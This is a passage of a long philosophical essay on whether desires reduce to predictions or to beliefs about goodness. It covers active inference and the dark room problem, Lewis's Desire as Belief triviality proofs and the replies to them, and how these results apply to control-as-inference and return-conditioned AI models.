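| Planning to minimise risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, only the full method checked any rocks. The other agents went straight to the exit, because sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average and they placed no value on information. Much of the agent's behaviour therefore comes from terms that its designers added to the objective, rather than from its preferences about states and observations.

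### Why not stay in a dark room?

A warm, dark, empty room would satisfy the commuter's expectation of 20°C, and nothing in it would surprise her. If she acts only to reduce prediction error, it isn't clear why she would ever leave. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the *dark room problem*. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the sum of its prediction errors.

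In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that agents make optimistic predictions. The commuter also expects to be well fed, so as she grows hungry in the dark, her prediction error rises until she goes to find food. Some of these expectations are innate. For example, the body keeps predicting an adequate level of blood sugar throughout a famine. People learn others from their parents and peers or by repeating an action. These expectations have no fixed ranking, so a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh those about food.

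Van de Cruys and colleagues were replying to Sun and Firestone (2020), who worried that this sort of answer is trivial, since it might only amount to saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will. Sun and Firestone pointed out that people also dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that ordinary psychology is just as circular when it explains giving to charity by a wish to be charitable, whereas their theory can explain how a person learned the expectation. They also say that the theory makes testable predictions once someone has specified an organism's body and initial expectations. That is a fair standard, but theorists don't meet it if they add a new expectation to explain each new behaviour.

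A second reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises prediction error in the long term will explore, and that this will lead it out of the dark. The formula for G supports this only in part. A familiar dark room has no novelty, which counts against staying, but it also has no ambiguity, which counts in favour. Once the commuter has explored the rest of the house, novelty gives her no further reason to leave, so the reason has to come from her preferences. As Sun and Firestone also argue, not everything that draws people out of dark rooms is useful exploration, even in the long run.

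In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) judged the available solutions either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute. In a later letter, Klein compared the problem to grammar. A theory of syntax can account for all the grammatical sentences and still be wrong about how speakers produce them. Likewise, a predictive theory that fits people's behaviour must also show how a brain with limited space, speed and energy could work that way.

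### Expectations that must and must not change

Another objection concerns learning. Junker and colleagues credit it to Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) and illustrate it with contaminated drinking water. Suppose instead that the commuter predicts that she turns on her gas heater when she is cold. If she can revise this prediction like any other, a week of cold evenings without gas is evidence that she is someone who sits in the cold. She could then remove the prediction error by accepting this, and the prediction would stop driving her to act. If the prediction resists all evidence, she will still turn on the heater after she learns that it leaks. The theory therefore needs unrevisable predictions to explain action and revisable ones to explain how she learns what is worth doing.

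A theorist could add exceptions, such as "unless the heater leaks", but the list would have to cover nearly every situation the commuter might face. On the Humean theory, she can keep her other beliefs and change a desire, so that she now strongly prefers an electric heater.

The leaking heater is a weaker example than it looks, because she has learned what using the heater would do, and she presumably already wanted to avoid being poisoned. A planner that forecasts the results of its actions could deal with the leak by updating its forecast, without changing what it values. The dilemma is stronger when her values change, for example if she spends a month in a cool house and comes to prefer 17°C.

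In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Andy Clark argues against the critics that a single construct can play the roles of both belief and desire. On his account, desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to bring about action. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the direction of fit can keep changing, depending on how confident a person is of reaching the expected state. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics has a goal to live up to. If she discovers that she isn't that good and lowers her expectation, the expectation becomes more like a belief. They also propose that people learn when to act and when to update their expectations, so this choice is part of the predictive model.

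Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. Precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. To reach for a mug by prediction alone, a person would have to predict that her hand is already there and discount signals that it is still by her side. But people can watch their hand as it moves and correct it if something knocks it off course. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of every level.

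The simple formula for free energy allows an answer to the zero-sum argument. The commuter can estimate the room at 12.8°C, close to the truth, and still reduce F by turning on the heater. The expected 20°C must resist revision, but it is a separate quantity from her estimate. This answers the objection, but it does so by using two quantities with different roles, as Yon and colleagues recommend. The separation is also imperfect, because the expected 20°C pulls her estimate of the present temperature upwards, and a desire for warmth shouldn't make the room seem warmer than it is.

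Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence that people with a drug addiction can feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things they believe have no effect. These cases are good evidence for at least two kinds of state, an expectation about an action's results and an urge to act. But the urge could still be a prediction, since an expectation about one's own future actions could differ from an expectation about how pleasant they will be.

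### Preferences kept apart from forecasts

Two groups have tried to reconcile the theory with ordinary talk of desire. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the expected free energy formula play the role people ordinarily give to desires. The formula supports this argument, because when the forecast q and the preferred distribution p̂ disagree, the agent looks for a plan that changes q, and nothing in the formula changes p̂ to match. Philosophers attribute this direction of fit to desire.

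Junker and colleagues instead divide predictive processing into two theories. In the *optimistic* version, which includes the replies by Clark and by Van de Cruys and colleagues, agents expect favourable outcomes, and precise predictions alone move them to act. Junker and colleagues consider this version anti-Humean and say it is limited in what it can explain, because it faces Klein's dilemma and requires agents to misrepresent their surroundings. The *preference* version uses expected free energy, and they argue that it contains desires under another name.

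Their evidence is the way programmers build such agents. One table, A, stores the probability of each observation in each state. Another, B, stores how actions change the state. A third, C, stores the preferred outcomes. Suppose the commuter moves to a flat where the heating never works. She updates A and B until she correctly expects every evening to be cold, but the preferred outcome in C is still warmth, so she wants something she doesn't expect. She also ranks her plans by C, so on this account C has all the functions of a desire.

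Some theorists resist that conclusion. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe a preference as an implicit prior belief that the agent will get what it prefers, and say this replaces the notion of value. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this technical sense just means a probability distribution, which can have either direction of fit depending on how the agent uses it.

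A separate table isn't enough, though, if the agent updates it the same way as the others. In a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues, agents learned their preferences from how often they observed each outcome. In simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in an Italian restaurant. It happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and orders it for life. Such an agent would come to like whatever it expected, so its desires would depend on its beliefs. The preference version can be Humean in practice only if it has a separate way of learning values, which most current models leave unspecified.

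The formula for G largely supports the claim that preferences and forecasts are distinct, because a designer can replace p̂ with a preference for cold rooms without changing any forecast. But p̂ still behaves partly like a prediction. In the case of the two heaters, an agent with a mild preference for warmth tries to be cold some of the time.

Curiosity raises a harder problem for the Humean reading. Junker and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no preferred outcomes still acts to reduce its uncertainty. They say this part of the score rests on a kind of belief, an expectation of how uncertain the agent will be. Either curiosity is a desire that the designer built into the formula instead of table C, or something other than a desire is moving the agent, contrary to the Humean claim that only desires can motivate.

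Some theorists go further and argue from Friston's *free energy principle* that goals and rewards don't really exist. The principle holds that anything that persists will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may mean only that we can describe any such system as if it minimised free energy. That description fits rocks and oil drops as well as people, so it doesn't settle what goes on inside any of them, and people may still have desires.

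Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour a reply that starts from the idea that the brain prioritises some predictions over others. Junker and colleagues had already raised a difficulty for such accounts. If the person adjusts these priorities to suit what she is trying to do, the explanation already assumes that she wants something.

*Born to Act*, a preprint that also rejects the division between belief and desire, proposes that the priorities come from feeling. It defines desire as an inference from changes in how the agent feels to how much precision to give each course of action. It also implies that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or depression in some sense desire what makes them suffer, whereas Yon and colleagues use obsessive-compulsive disorder to show that urges and beliefs do not always match. By Junker and colleagues'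 criteria, the proposal may be more Humean than the preprint claims. If feeling warm can make the commuter more inclined to use the heater without changing her forecast of what the heater will do, then her inclination is updated in its own way, which is what they require of a desire.

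## Can a desire be a belief that something is good?

Predictive theories try to do without separate desires by explaining them as expectations about what will happen. Another approach explains them as beliefs about what would be good. On this view, the commuter's desire to catch the 8:15 is just her belief that catching it would be good, so the desire changes whenever the belief does. The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into an equation, which he called *Desire as Belief*, and tried to prove that no rational person could satisfy it except in trivial cases.

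Lewis (1999) starts *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, with a hiring decision. Neiss is your old friend and good company. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your inclinations, because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief has moved you without desire. Lewis replies that you do want to hire the best candidate, but that this desire is "cold", meaning that you take no pleasure in the thought of doing it. This reply works only if the cold desire is something more than the belief, so Lewis needed an argument that the two can't be the same.

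### Credence and desirability

Lewis represents a rational person's state of mind with two functions. Her *credence* C(A) is how strongly she believes a proposition A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her *desirability* V(A), a measure that Lewis took from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, is how good she expects things to be if A is true. It is a weighted average:

V(A) = Σ C(S_i | A) V(A and S_i)

Here the S_i are possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If the commuter gives catching her train a value of 1 and missing it 0, V(cycle) is 0.9 and V(bus) is 0.3. The value of a *tautology*, which is true whatever happens, is the value she currently expects. This is 0.6 if she is equally likely to cycle or take the bus. One can think of V as measuring how welcome a piece of news would be.

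Desire as Belief is the equation

V(A) = C(good A)

where "good A" is the proposition that it would be good if A were true. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, emphasise that a single fixed rule pairs each A with its "good A", and that the equation has to hold whatever the person's credences are. V also has to stay between 0 and 1, because credences do.

The equation doesn't specify what goodness is. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that "good A" could even mean that A would satisfy the person's own desires. Lewis's argument, if it works, is therefore as awkward for people who think value depends on our desires as for people who think it is objective.

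### The proof

Let A be the proposition that the council has closed the road by the station to cars. The commuter doesn't know whether A is true or whether it would be good. *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne, 2015) gives a short proof that Desire as Belief forces her into an absurd opinion.

1. Let B be any proposition, and suppose she learns "A or B". This doesn't change V(A), which depends only on the possibilities in which A is true. "A or B" is true in all of them, so the news rules none of them out.
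2. The equation held before she learned this and must still hold afterwards. Her credence in "good A" therefore can't have changed either, so C(good A | A or B) = C(good A). In other words, "good A" is independent of "A or B".
3. B can be any proposition, so let it be "good A" itself. Independence runs in both directions, so C(A or good A | good A) = C(A or good A). The left side is 1, because "good A" guarantees "A or good A". The right side must then be 1 as well.

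So before anyone tells her anything, she must be certain that the road has closed or that closing it would be good. Russell and Hawthorne put the result this way: "whatever is not good, must be the case". By the same reasoning, she must be certain that an earthquake has happened or that one would be good. The proof requires only that she give both A and "good A" credence above zero.

A numerical example shows where the equation fails. Suppose A and "good A" are independent and she gives each a credence of 0.5. V(A) is also 0.5, as Desire as Belief requires. Then a councillor she trusts completely tells her that at least one of the two is true.

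| | Before | After she learns "A or good A" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and closing is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Closed, and closing is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Not closed, but closing would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Not closed, and closing would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |
| C(good A) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| V(A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Her credence that closing the road would be good rises to 0.67. But among the cases where the road has closed, half are still good, so V(A) stays at 0.5.

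Lewis's original proof was longer and used a more general rule for updating credences. He replaced it with a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999). The short proof relies on these premises:

- The equation holds for every rational combination of credences and values, including those that a person reaches by learning something.
- "Good A" is one fixed proposition, whose content stays the same while her credences change.
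- She updates by conditioning, and she can learn mixtures of fact and value such as "A or good A".
- Learning changes the probabilities of the remaining possibilities but not their values.
- Desirability is Jeffrey's V, which weights outcomes by their probability given A.

### Does the argument assume too much?

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that Lewis's reasoning is unsound because it assumes something that Desire as Belief rules out. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good for H to be true and trivially not good for it to be false, so Desire as Belief gives V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. Since V is an average, V(A) is then C(H | A), and the equation turns into

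C(good A) = C(H | A)

Campbell concludes that the credence in "good A" is already conditional on A, so conditioning on A again has no effect. In Campbell's view, Lewis begs the question by spreading credence over A and "good A" as though they were logically separate, as the table above does.

This charge doesn't apply to the short proof, which doesn't assume any particular spread of credence. The proof uses the rule that when a person learns something a proposition guarantees, her credence in the proposition rises, unless she was already certain of what she learned. If "good A" doesn't obey this rule, it isn't an ordinary proposition, and it is unclear in what sense anyone believes it. Campbell also anticipates a different response from Lewis, who had argued in 1976 that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence. Campbell answers that this would be a new argument,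 and that philosophers still dispute the 1976 result.

A more promising reply limits what the commuter can learn. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, split every possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and treat credences about the two as independent. If A is purely factual and "good A" is purely evaluative, no factual news can change her credence in "good A", and Desire as Belief holds before and after she learns any facts. The councillor's message mixes fact and value, and Bradley and List see no reason to expect the commuter's desires to stay the same after such a message.

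The problem with this reply is that facts often do bear on what is good. If the commuter finds out that closing the road would send lorries past a school, she should become less confident that closing it would be good. Bradley and List partly allow for this. They consider the equation most defensible for complete factual possibilities, where A already includes the lorries and every other fact. The equation may then fail for an ordinary proposition such as "the road has closed", so it does not cover most everyday desires.

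Bradley and Stefánsson instead reject *Invariance*, the assumption that V(A) doesn't change when a person learns that A is true. Jeffrey kept the desirability of a tautology constant, normally at zero, because a tautology is never news. Once the commuter is certain that the road has closed, its closing is no longer news to her either, so V(A) should also be zero. Likewise, she might pay £5 to have the road closed, but she would pay nothing if she knew it already was. Stefánsson also questions Invariance in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, but notes that Jeffrey assumed it in some form.

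Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include the truth about what is good. Suppose that pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer forever. He says he would have to rate this possibility highly, however sure he is that pain is in fact bad, because the possibility includes the standard for judging it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument needs propositions that describe their own goodness, which an anti-Humean need not accept.

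Giving up Invariance isn't enough to save the simple equation. Suppose the commuter learns that the road has closed and that this is good. Her credence in "good A" is now 1, but V(A) is at the neutral value because A is certain. If she learns instead that the road has closed and that this is not good, her credence in "good A" is 0, and V(A) is at the same neutral value. The equation would then require the neutral value to be both 1 and 0, which is impossible. Anyone who defends the equation by giving up Invariance therefore also has to let the content of "good A" change.

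### Goodness that changes with the believer

Hájek and Pettit let each combination of credences and values have its own rule for choosing "good A", whereas Lewis requires one rule to work for every combination. So after the councillor's news, "good A" can be a different proposition, with a credence of 0.5, rather than the one whose credence rose to 0.67.

Lewis had seen this possibility and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", since one can nearly always find some proposition with the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory. They add that a match can't always be found. In the table, the three remaining cases each have a credence of one third, and no combination of them adds up to 0.5, so the commuter would have to divide the possibilities more finely to find one.

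They also describe ethical theories in which the content of "good" changes for a reason. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore discussed, "A is good" means "I approve of A", so its content depends on who is speaking. A familiar difficulty is that two people who argue about whether the closure is good would not be contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people can still treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. Subjectivism also poses a problem for anyone who wants to replace desires with beliefs, because the commuter's belief that the closure is good would be about her own approval and so would depend on the attitude it was supposed to replace.

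Their example of rightness avoids that problem. Some consequentialists say that the right action is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. What is right for the commuter then changes as she learns more, even if what is good never changes. This gives an independent reason for the content to shift, but only for propositions about actions she could take, whereas Lewis's equation was about every proposition.

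### From believing to expecting

*Causal decision theory* measures an action's desirability only by what the action would bring about, whereas Jeffrey's V also gives the action credit for being a sign of something good. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and then argue that an anti-Humean can escape it by adopting a causal theory. The first step of the short proof can fail there, because the value of A may depend on credences about possibilities in which A is false, and learning "A or B" can change those credences. However, not every form of causal decision theory blocks the argument. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised agents.

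Bradley and Stefánsson give a counterexample to the simple equation that works on either measure. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and will drown unless somebody saves them. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good. You care equally about both friends, so you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and tossing a coin that saves both on heads and neither on tails. If saving neither has a value of 0 and saving both has a value of 1, saving Ann has a value of 0.5. Desire as Belief would then require you to be only 50% confident that saving her is good. If six friends fell in, your confidence that saving any particular one is good could be no higher than one in six.

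The equation wrongly treats the probability that something is good as a measure of how good it is. Russell and Hawthorne give the example of a box that very probably contains a pair of socks but might contain a deadly python. Getting the box would probably be slightly good, but nobody would want it because of the risk of the python.

*Expected* goodness takes both quantities into account. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes *Desire as Expectation*:

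V(A) = Σ i × C(G_i | A)

Here G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Broome rejects Lewis's equation but keeps the decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson show that his formula is Jeffrey's with the possibilities sorted by how good they are. The formula also passes the councillor test, because every credence in it is conditional on A, and news that is true wherever A is true leaves those credences unchanged.

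Huw Price had already suggested a conditional version with only two levels of goodness in 1989. As Campbell describes it, Price's equation is

V(A) = C(good A | A)

In the table, C(good A | A) and V(A) are both 0.5 before and after the news. In his 1996 paper, Lewis split Desire as Belief into the equation V(A) = C(good A | A) and the claim that C(good A | A) = C(good A), and blamed the contradiction on that claim. Price keeps the equation and drops the claim. In effect, he ties the desire for the closure to how good it will prove to be if it happens, while Lewis's original equation ties it to how good the closure would be whether or not it happens.

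If the neutral value stays constant, as Bradley and Stefánsson recommend, even Broome's equation needs an adjustment. On the commuter's original scale, the tautology has a value of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from every value gives catching the train 0.4, missing it −0.6, and cycling 0.3. Once she knows that she will cycle, she expects 0.9 on the original scale, so the new values are 0.1 for catching the train, −0.9 for missing it, and 0 for cycling. The probability of catching the train by bicycle is still 0.9, but catching it now has a different level of goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let the content of each G_i depend on her values at the time. This change is much milder than the one in Moore's subjectivism, because only the zero point has moved and she still prefers catching the train to missing it by the same amount.

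### Desire by Necessity

Lewis himself accepted that one thesis connecting belief and desire was consistent. He called it *Desire by Necessity*, and Campbell gives it as

V(A) = C(G | A)

where G is, roughly, the proposition that something objectively good happens. Every rational person desires G, and desires anything else exactly as far as it makes G probable. The commuter's values have this form if G is the proposition that she catches the train: V(cycle) = C(train | cycle) = 0.9. But Desire by Necessity makes the much stronger claim that G is the same for everybody. One G has to work for all rational people, however different their upbringing or tastes.

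According to Campbell, Lewis thought that Price's equation amounts to Desire by Necessity. One can see why by applying it to a possibility so specific that it settles everything, including whether it is itself good, so that its desirability is either 1 or 0. If G is the proposition true in exactly those possibilities whose desirability is 1, then because V is an average, V(A) is the share of A's probability that lies within G, which is C(G | A). Bradley and Stefánsson would object to possibilities that settle their own goodness. Lewis granted that Price's version is anti-Humean but called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

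Campbell explains this verdict by separating two Humean claims: that a person's beliefs don't determine her desires, and that rational people with the same starting credences and the same evidence can want different things. Desire by Necessity denies both, and Lewis was looking for an opponent who denied only the first. It also seems unsatisfying as an anti-Humean theory because V(G) is C(G | G), which is 1 whatever the person believes. Her beliefs affect what she wants as a means, but no change of belief could create or remove her desire for G. This looks much like Hume's picture, except that it has a single compulsory desire instead of many optional ones.

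Campbell denies that his repaired version of Desire as Belief reduces to this thesis. The two have the same formula, but in his version G can be a different proposition for each person. People can therefore still disagree about values, but a Humean can also easily accept his version, because if G can be whatever a person ultimately wants, the formula merely describes somebody who pursues one goal.

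Desire by Necessity may not be entirely safe either. In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that the thesis and three other conditions, each of which Nissan-Rozen considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases. The result also applies to Broome's Desire as Expectation, which Nissan-Rozen treats as the same thesis. It doesn't make the conditional formula inconsistent on its own, but anyone who accepts the formula in a non-trivial case has to reject at least one of the other conditions. Lewis's theorem, by contrast, leaves defenders of Desire as Belief to look for a fault in ordinary decision theory.

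### Which connections between desire and belief survive?

Lewis's theorem rules out an equality between V(A) and the unconditional credence in a fixed proposition about A, if the equality has to hold whatever the person learns. Hájek and Pettit note that near-equality and proportionality fail too, because some news makes the two quantities differ greatly.

Russell and Hawthorne extend the result to principles that don't put credence and desirability on one scale. One is the seemingly obvious principle that if you learn that A is better than B, you should then desire A more than B. This can't hold if you also learn that both are true, because each is then as certain as a tautology, so V(A) and V(B) are equal. The principle would therefore imply that if winning a million dollars is better than having a pleasant lunch, you can't have both. Russell and Hawthorne find the same fault in the principle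 that you should value A at x on learning that its value is x.

The problem also arises without certainty. If you will get either both the million dollars and the lunch or neither, then news of one is news of the other, and V gives them the same value. You would still say the money is the better part. So part of the problem comes from using V to measure desire. V measures how welcome the news of A would be, including everything A is a sign of, but people often want one part of a package more than another.

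Lewis's theorem doesn't rule out conditional connections between desire and beliefs about goodness. A person's desire for A can equal the goodness she expects given A, whether goodness has many levels, as in Broome's equation, or two, as in Price's. Her desire for A can also equal her unconditional degree of belief that A is good, if the content of "good A" changes with her state of mind or if she never learns anything that mixes fact with value.

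None of these equations proves that a desire is a belief. Lewis thought it made no difference whether one spoke of desires that are necessarily connected to beliefs or of single states that are both. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree, because they take Desire as Belief to be a claim about what rationality requires. They quote Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, who allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A desire and a belief can match in every rational person and still be separate states.

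The surviving equations also leave open whether the desire or the goodness comes first. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his. Both would calculate the same V, but a Humean can say that the commuter's world is better when she catches the train because she wants to catch it, while an anti-Humean can say that she wants to catch it because she believes the world is better when she does.

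## Do Lewis's results apply to a predictor conditioned on success?

Lewis's main theorem concerns rules that tie the desire for each action to the credence in a separate proposition, "this action would be good". Control as inference instead uses only one proposition, that the optimality variable O equals 1, and weights every action by the probability of that proposition given the action. This has the form of Desire by Necessity, which Lewis thought consistent, so his main proof doesn't apply.

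### One proposition for every action

When there is only one decision to make, Levine's backward message for an action is P(O = 1 | a). If O equals 1 exactly when the commuter catches her train, the messages are 0.9 for cycling and 0.3 for the bus. Levine's formula is the same as Lewis's, V(A) = C(G | A), if we read the model's probabilities as credences and let G be the proposition that O equals 1.

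This follows from the definitions, but it needs one check, because Jeffrey's theory requires a proposition's desirability to be an average over the ways it could come true. Suppose four mornings in five are dry, and when she cycles, she catches the train on 95% of dry mornings and 70% of wet ones. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which equals the message for cycling. The laws of probability guarantee that the two are equal.

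Suppose all she learns about a morning in her diary is that she cycled or caught the train. This rules out the 70 mornings on which she took the bus and missed the train. Her credence that she caught the train rises from 0.6 to 0.92, but the value of cycling stays at 0.9 because all 100 cycling mornings remain. Desire as Belief failed because this kind of news could change one side of its equation and not the other. Here both sides are conditional on cycling, so the news changes neither.

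Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* does concern this formula. Unless the diary counts as trivial, it must violate at least one of the theorem's three other conditions, though the formula doesn't determine which one. A designer can ignore this, because control as inference needs only the formula and the laws of probability. Anyone who interprets O as goodness has to explain the violation, since Nissan-Rozen considers all three conditions reasonable.

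### O can stand for anything

According to Campbell, Lewis called Desire by Necessity "comparatively simple and unproblematic". But Lewis meant G to be one objective good for everyone, and even Campbell's version gives each agent a single G. Control as inference is even less restrictive, because a designer can choose a new O for each task.

With so much freedom, the formula puts almost no constraint on what the agent values. Hájek and Pettit point out that values can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 if they have upper and lower limits. If we do this for the value V(w) of each complete possibility w and stipulate that P(O = 1 | w) = V(w), then averaging gives V(A) = C(O = 1 | A) for every A, whatever the agent cares about. A commuter who hoped to miss her train would fit the formula as well as one who hoped to catch it. So control as inference shares the form of Lewis's thesis without its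 anti-Humean content.

The match with the original O holds only for exact conditioning. Levine's correction for random environments scores the back road by its mean reward of −9, whose exponential is about 0.0001, while the probability that O equals 1 given the road is 0.10. For a single decision, basing O on rescaled rewards can restore the match.

### Which formulations does the theorem reach?

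Other methods come closer to the view Lewis argued against. The table assumes that each proposition has fixed content and that the formula must still hold after the agent learns something.

| What the formula uses | Formula | Does the theorem reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, given A | V(A) = C(O = 1 given A) | No |
| Probability that A is good, given A | V(A) = C(good A given A) | No |
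| Probability that A is good | V(A) = C(good A) | Yes |
| Probability that A is the case | V(A) = C(A) | Yes |
| Probability that A is best | Chance of choosing A = C(A is best) | No |

The Physical Intelligence robots use the second formula. Their "Advantage: positive" label means that the action taken is good, so it means something different for each action. But the policy depends on the label's probability given the action, as in Price's conditional version of the thesis.

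Thompson sampling uses the last formula, which looks more like Desire as Belief because it assigns an unconditional credence to a separate proposition for each action. However, this credence determines how often the agent takes the action and doesn't measure the action's worth. In the example with N actions, the agent had a credence of 0.5 that action 2 was best, even though action 2 had the lowest expected reward.

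The fourth formula crudely expresses the idea that wanting something is just expecting it. Suppose the commuter learns that her room is warm or her radio is on. This doesn't change V(warm), but it raises her credence that the room is warm, unless she was already certain that at least one of the two was true. The same argument works with any other proposition in place of the radio, however unlikely, so the formula can continue to hold only if she is already certain that the room is warm. She could then want only what she was already sure she had. Clark's theory avoids this result because it counts a prediction as a desire only if it is in a position to bring about action.

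### An agent that knew it had succeeded

Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells the commuter, before she leaves home, that she will catch the train. The probability that she catches it is then 1 whether she cycles or takes the bus. Both actions are therefore worth 1, and she has no reason to prefer either. Yet the posterior probability of cycling is still 0.75.

The preference weakens gradually as the source becomes less reliable. In the table, the news directly sets her credence that she will catch the train, as in Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

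| Credence that she catches the train | Worth of cycling | Worth of the bus | Probability that she cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no news) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

As the prediction that she cycles becomes firmer, the difference in worth shrinks from 0.60 to nothing.

Bradley and Stefánsson give the general reason in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. For any proposition B and tautology T,

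V(T) = V(B) C(B) + V(not B) C(not B)

As the credence in B approaches 1, the second term vanishes and V(B) and V(T) become equal. This result led Bradley and Stefánsson to reject Invariance, and they find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't already have. The commuter wants the bicycle as a means to catching the train, so once she is certain of catching it, the bicycle adds nothing.

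A planner supposes that it succeeds without learning that it does, and *Conditional desirability* warns that conditional attitudes are not the ones an agent would acquire on learning the condition. But the indifference doesn't depend on treating supposing as learning. "She cycles and catches the train" and "she takes the bus and catches the train" are both worth 1 before she learns anything, so they are also equal when we suppose that she catches the train.

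The result depends on measuring worth by Jeffrey's V. Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis used V for the desirability of states of affairs but preferred causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, for choosing actions. Suppose that whether the bicycle would get her there is independent of whether the bus would. After the source's news, her credence is 0.975 that cycling would work and 0.475 that the bus would, so cycling is still the better choice under a causal theory. But under that theory she should cycle every time, and neither it nor Jeffrey's theory gives her a reason to cycle on exactly three mornings in four.

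That proportion depends partly on habit. If her habit of taking the bus is strong enough, the bus has the higher posterior probability, even though the two actions are still worth 0.9 and 0.3 before conditioning and 1 each afterwards. A draw from the posterior therefore predicts what she does on a successful morning, but is not in itself a preference between the bicycle and the bus.

The posterior is also the best policy for an agent that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, if its reward is the logarithm of the success rate. Such an agent would prefer the three-to-one mixture to cycling every day. But this is a preference about how to distribute its choices, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow for. On his measure, the mixture is worth 0.75, less than the 0.9 for always cycling. Sampling from the posterior is not enough reason to attribute this preference to a predictor.

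### Changing the goal and keeping the predictions

A return-conditioned model can be given a new goal without retraining. If a user asks a model of the commuter's diary for a morning when she missed the train instead of one when she caught it, the probability of cycling falls from 0.75 to 0.125. In Lewis's terms, the new request makes cycling worth 0.1 and the bus 0.7 but changes no credence about bicycles or buses.

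This fits a remark of Lewis's that Junker and colleagues quote: "Any values can go with any credences." But the request comes from the user, so its independence from the predictions doesn't show that the model itself has the desire. The user also can't request just any return, because conditioning requires the requested return to have a nonzero probability. Jeffrey's theory has a similar restriction, since V(A) is undefined when the agent's credence in A is zero, as Russell and Hawthorne explain.

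Goals held as priors are less independent of beliefs. The commuter in the cold room expected 20°C, which pulled her estimate of the present temperature up to 12.8°C. If her goal changes to 17°C, the estimate falls to 12.5°C, although the thermometer hasn't moved. When her expectation has the higher precision, the same change lowers the estimate from 19.2°C to 16.5°C. In this kind of model, a designer can't change what the agent pursues without also changing what it believes about the room. Klein's dilemma about revisable predictions builds on the same remark of Lewis's. Active inference models that keep preferences in a separate table avoid the problem.

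### Ideal agents and trained networks

All these results concern ideally rational attitudes. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if Desire as Belief were a claim about ordinary psychology, people's confused desires would be enough to refute it, without a theorem. A trained network need not be ideally rational either.

Russell and Hawthorne show that versions of the argument need only two principles about how an agent updates. The order in which the agent receives information must not matter, and receiving the same information twice must have the same effect as receiving it once. These versions don't require numerical probabilities or the standard rule for conditioning, so the argument could apply to a network that had nothing like exact credences. But training a network to predict text or actions doesn't guarantee that it satisfies either principle. A language model could respond differently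 when somebody reorders the facts in its prompt or repeats one.

Classifier-free guidance breaks the second principle by design, because a guidance weight of 2 counts the label twice. If the label were an ordinary proposition, conditioning on it again would change nothing.

A return-conditioned network may also have no credence that could serve as V. It can correctly predict the commuter's actions given the outcome without representing how likely she is to catch her train.

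## Where is the goal when a language model is conditioned on one?

A return-conditioned model has one obvious place for a goal, the number that the user requests, but a language model has at least three. The goal may be described in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Training may have shifted the model's weights (its parameters) so that it pursues the goal even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Or the goal may belong to a character whose words the model predicts. One way to tell these apart is to remove the prompt, or reverse the goal it describes, and see what the model does.

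### A goal in the prompt

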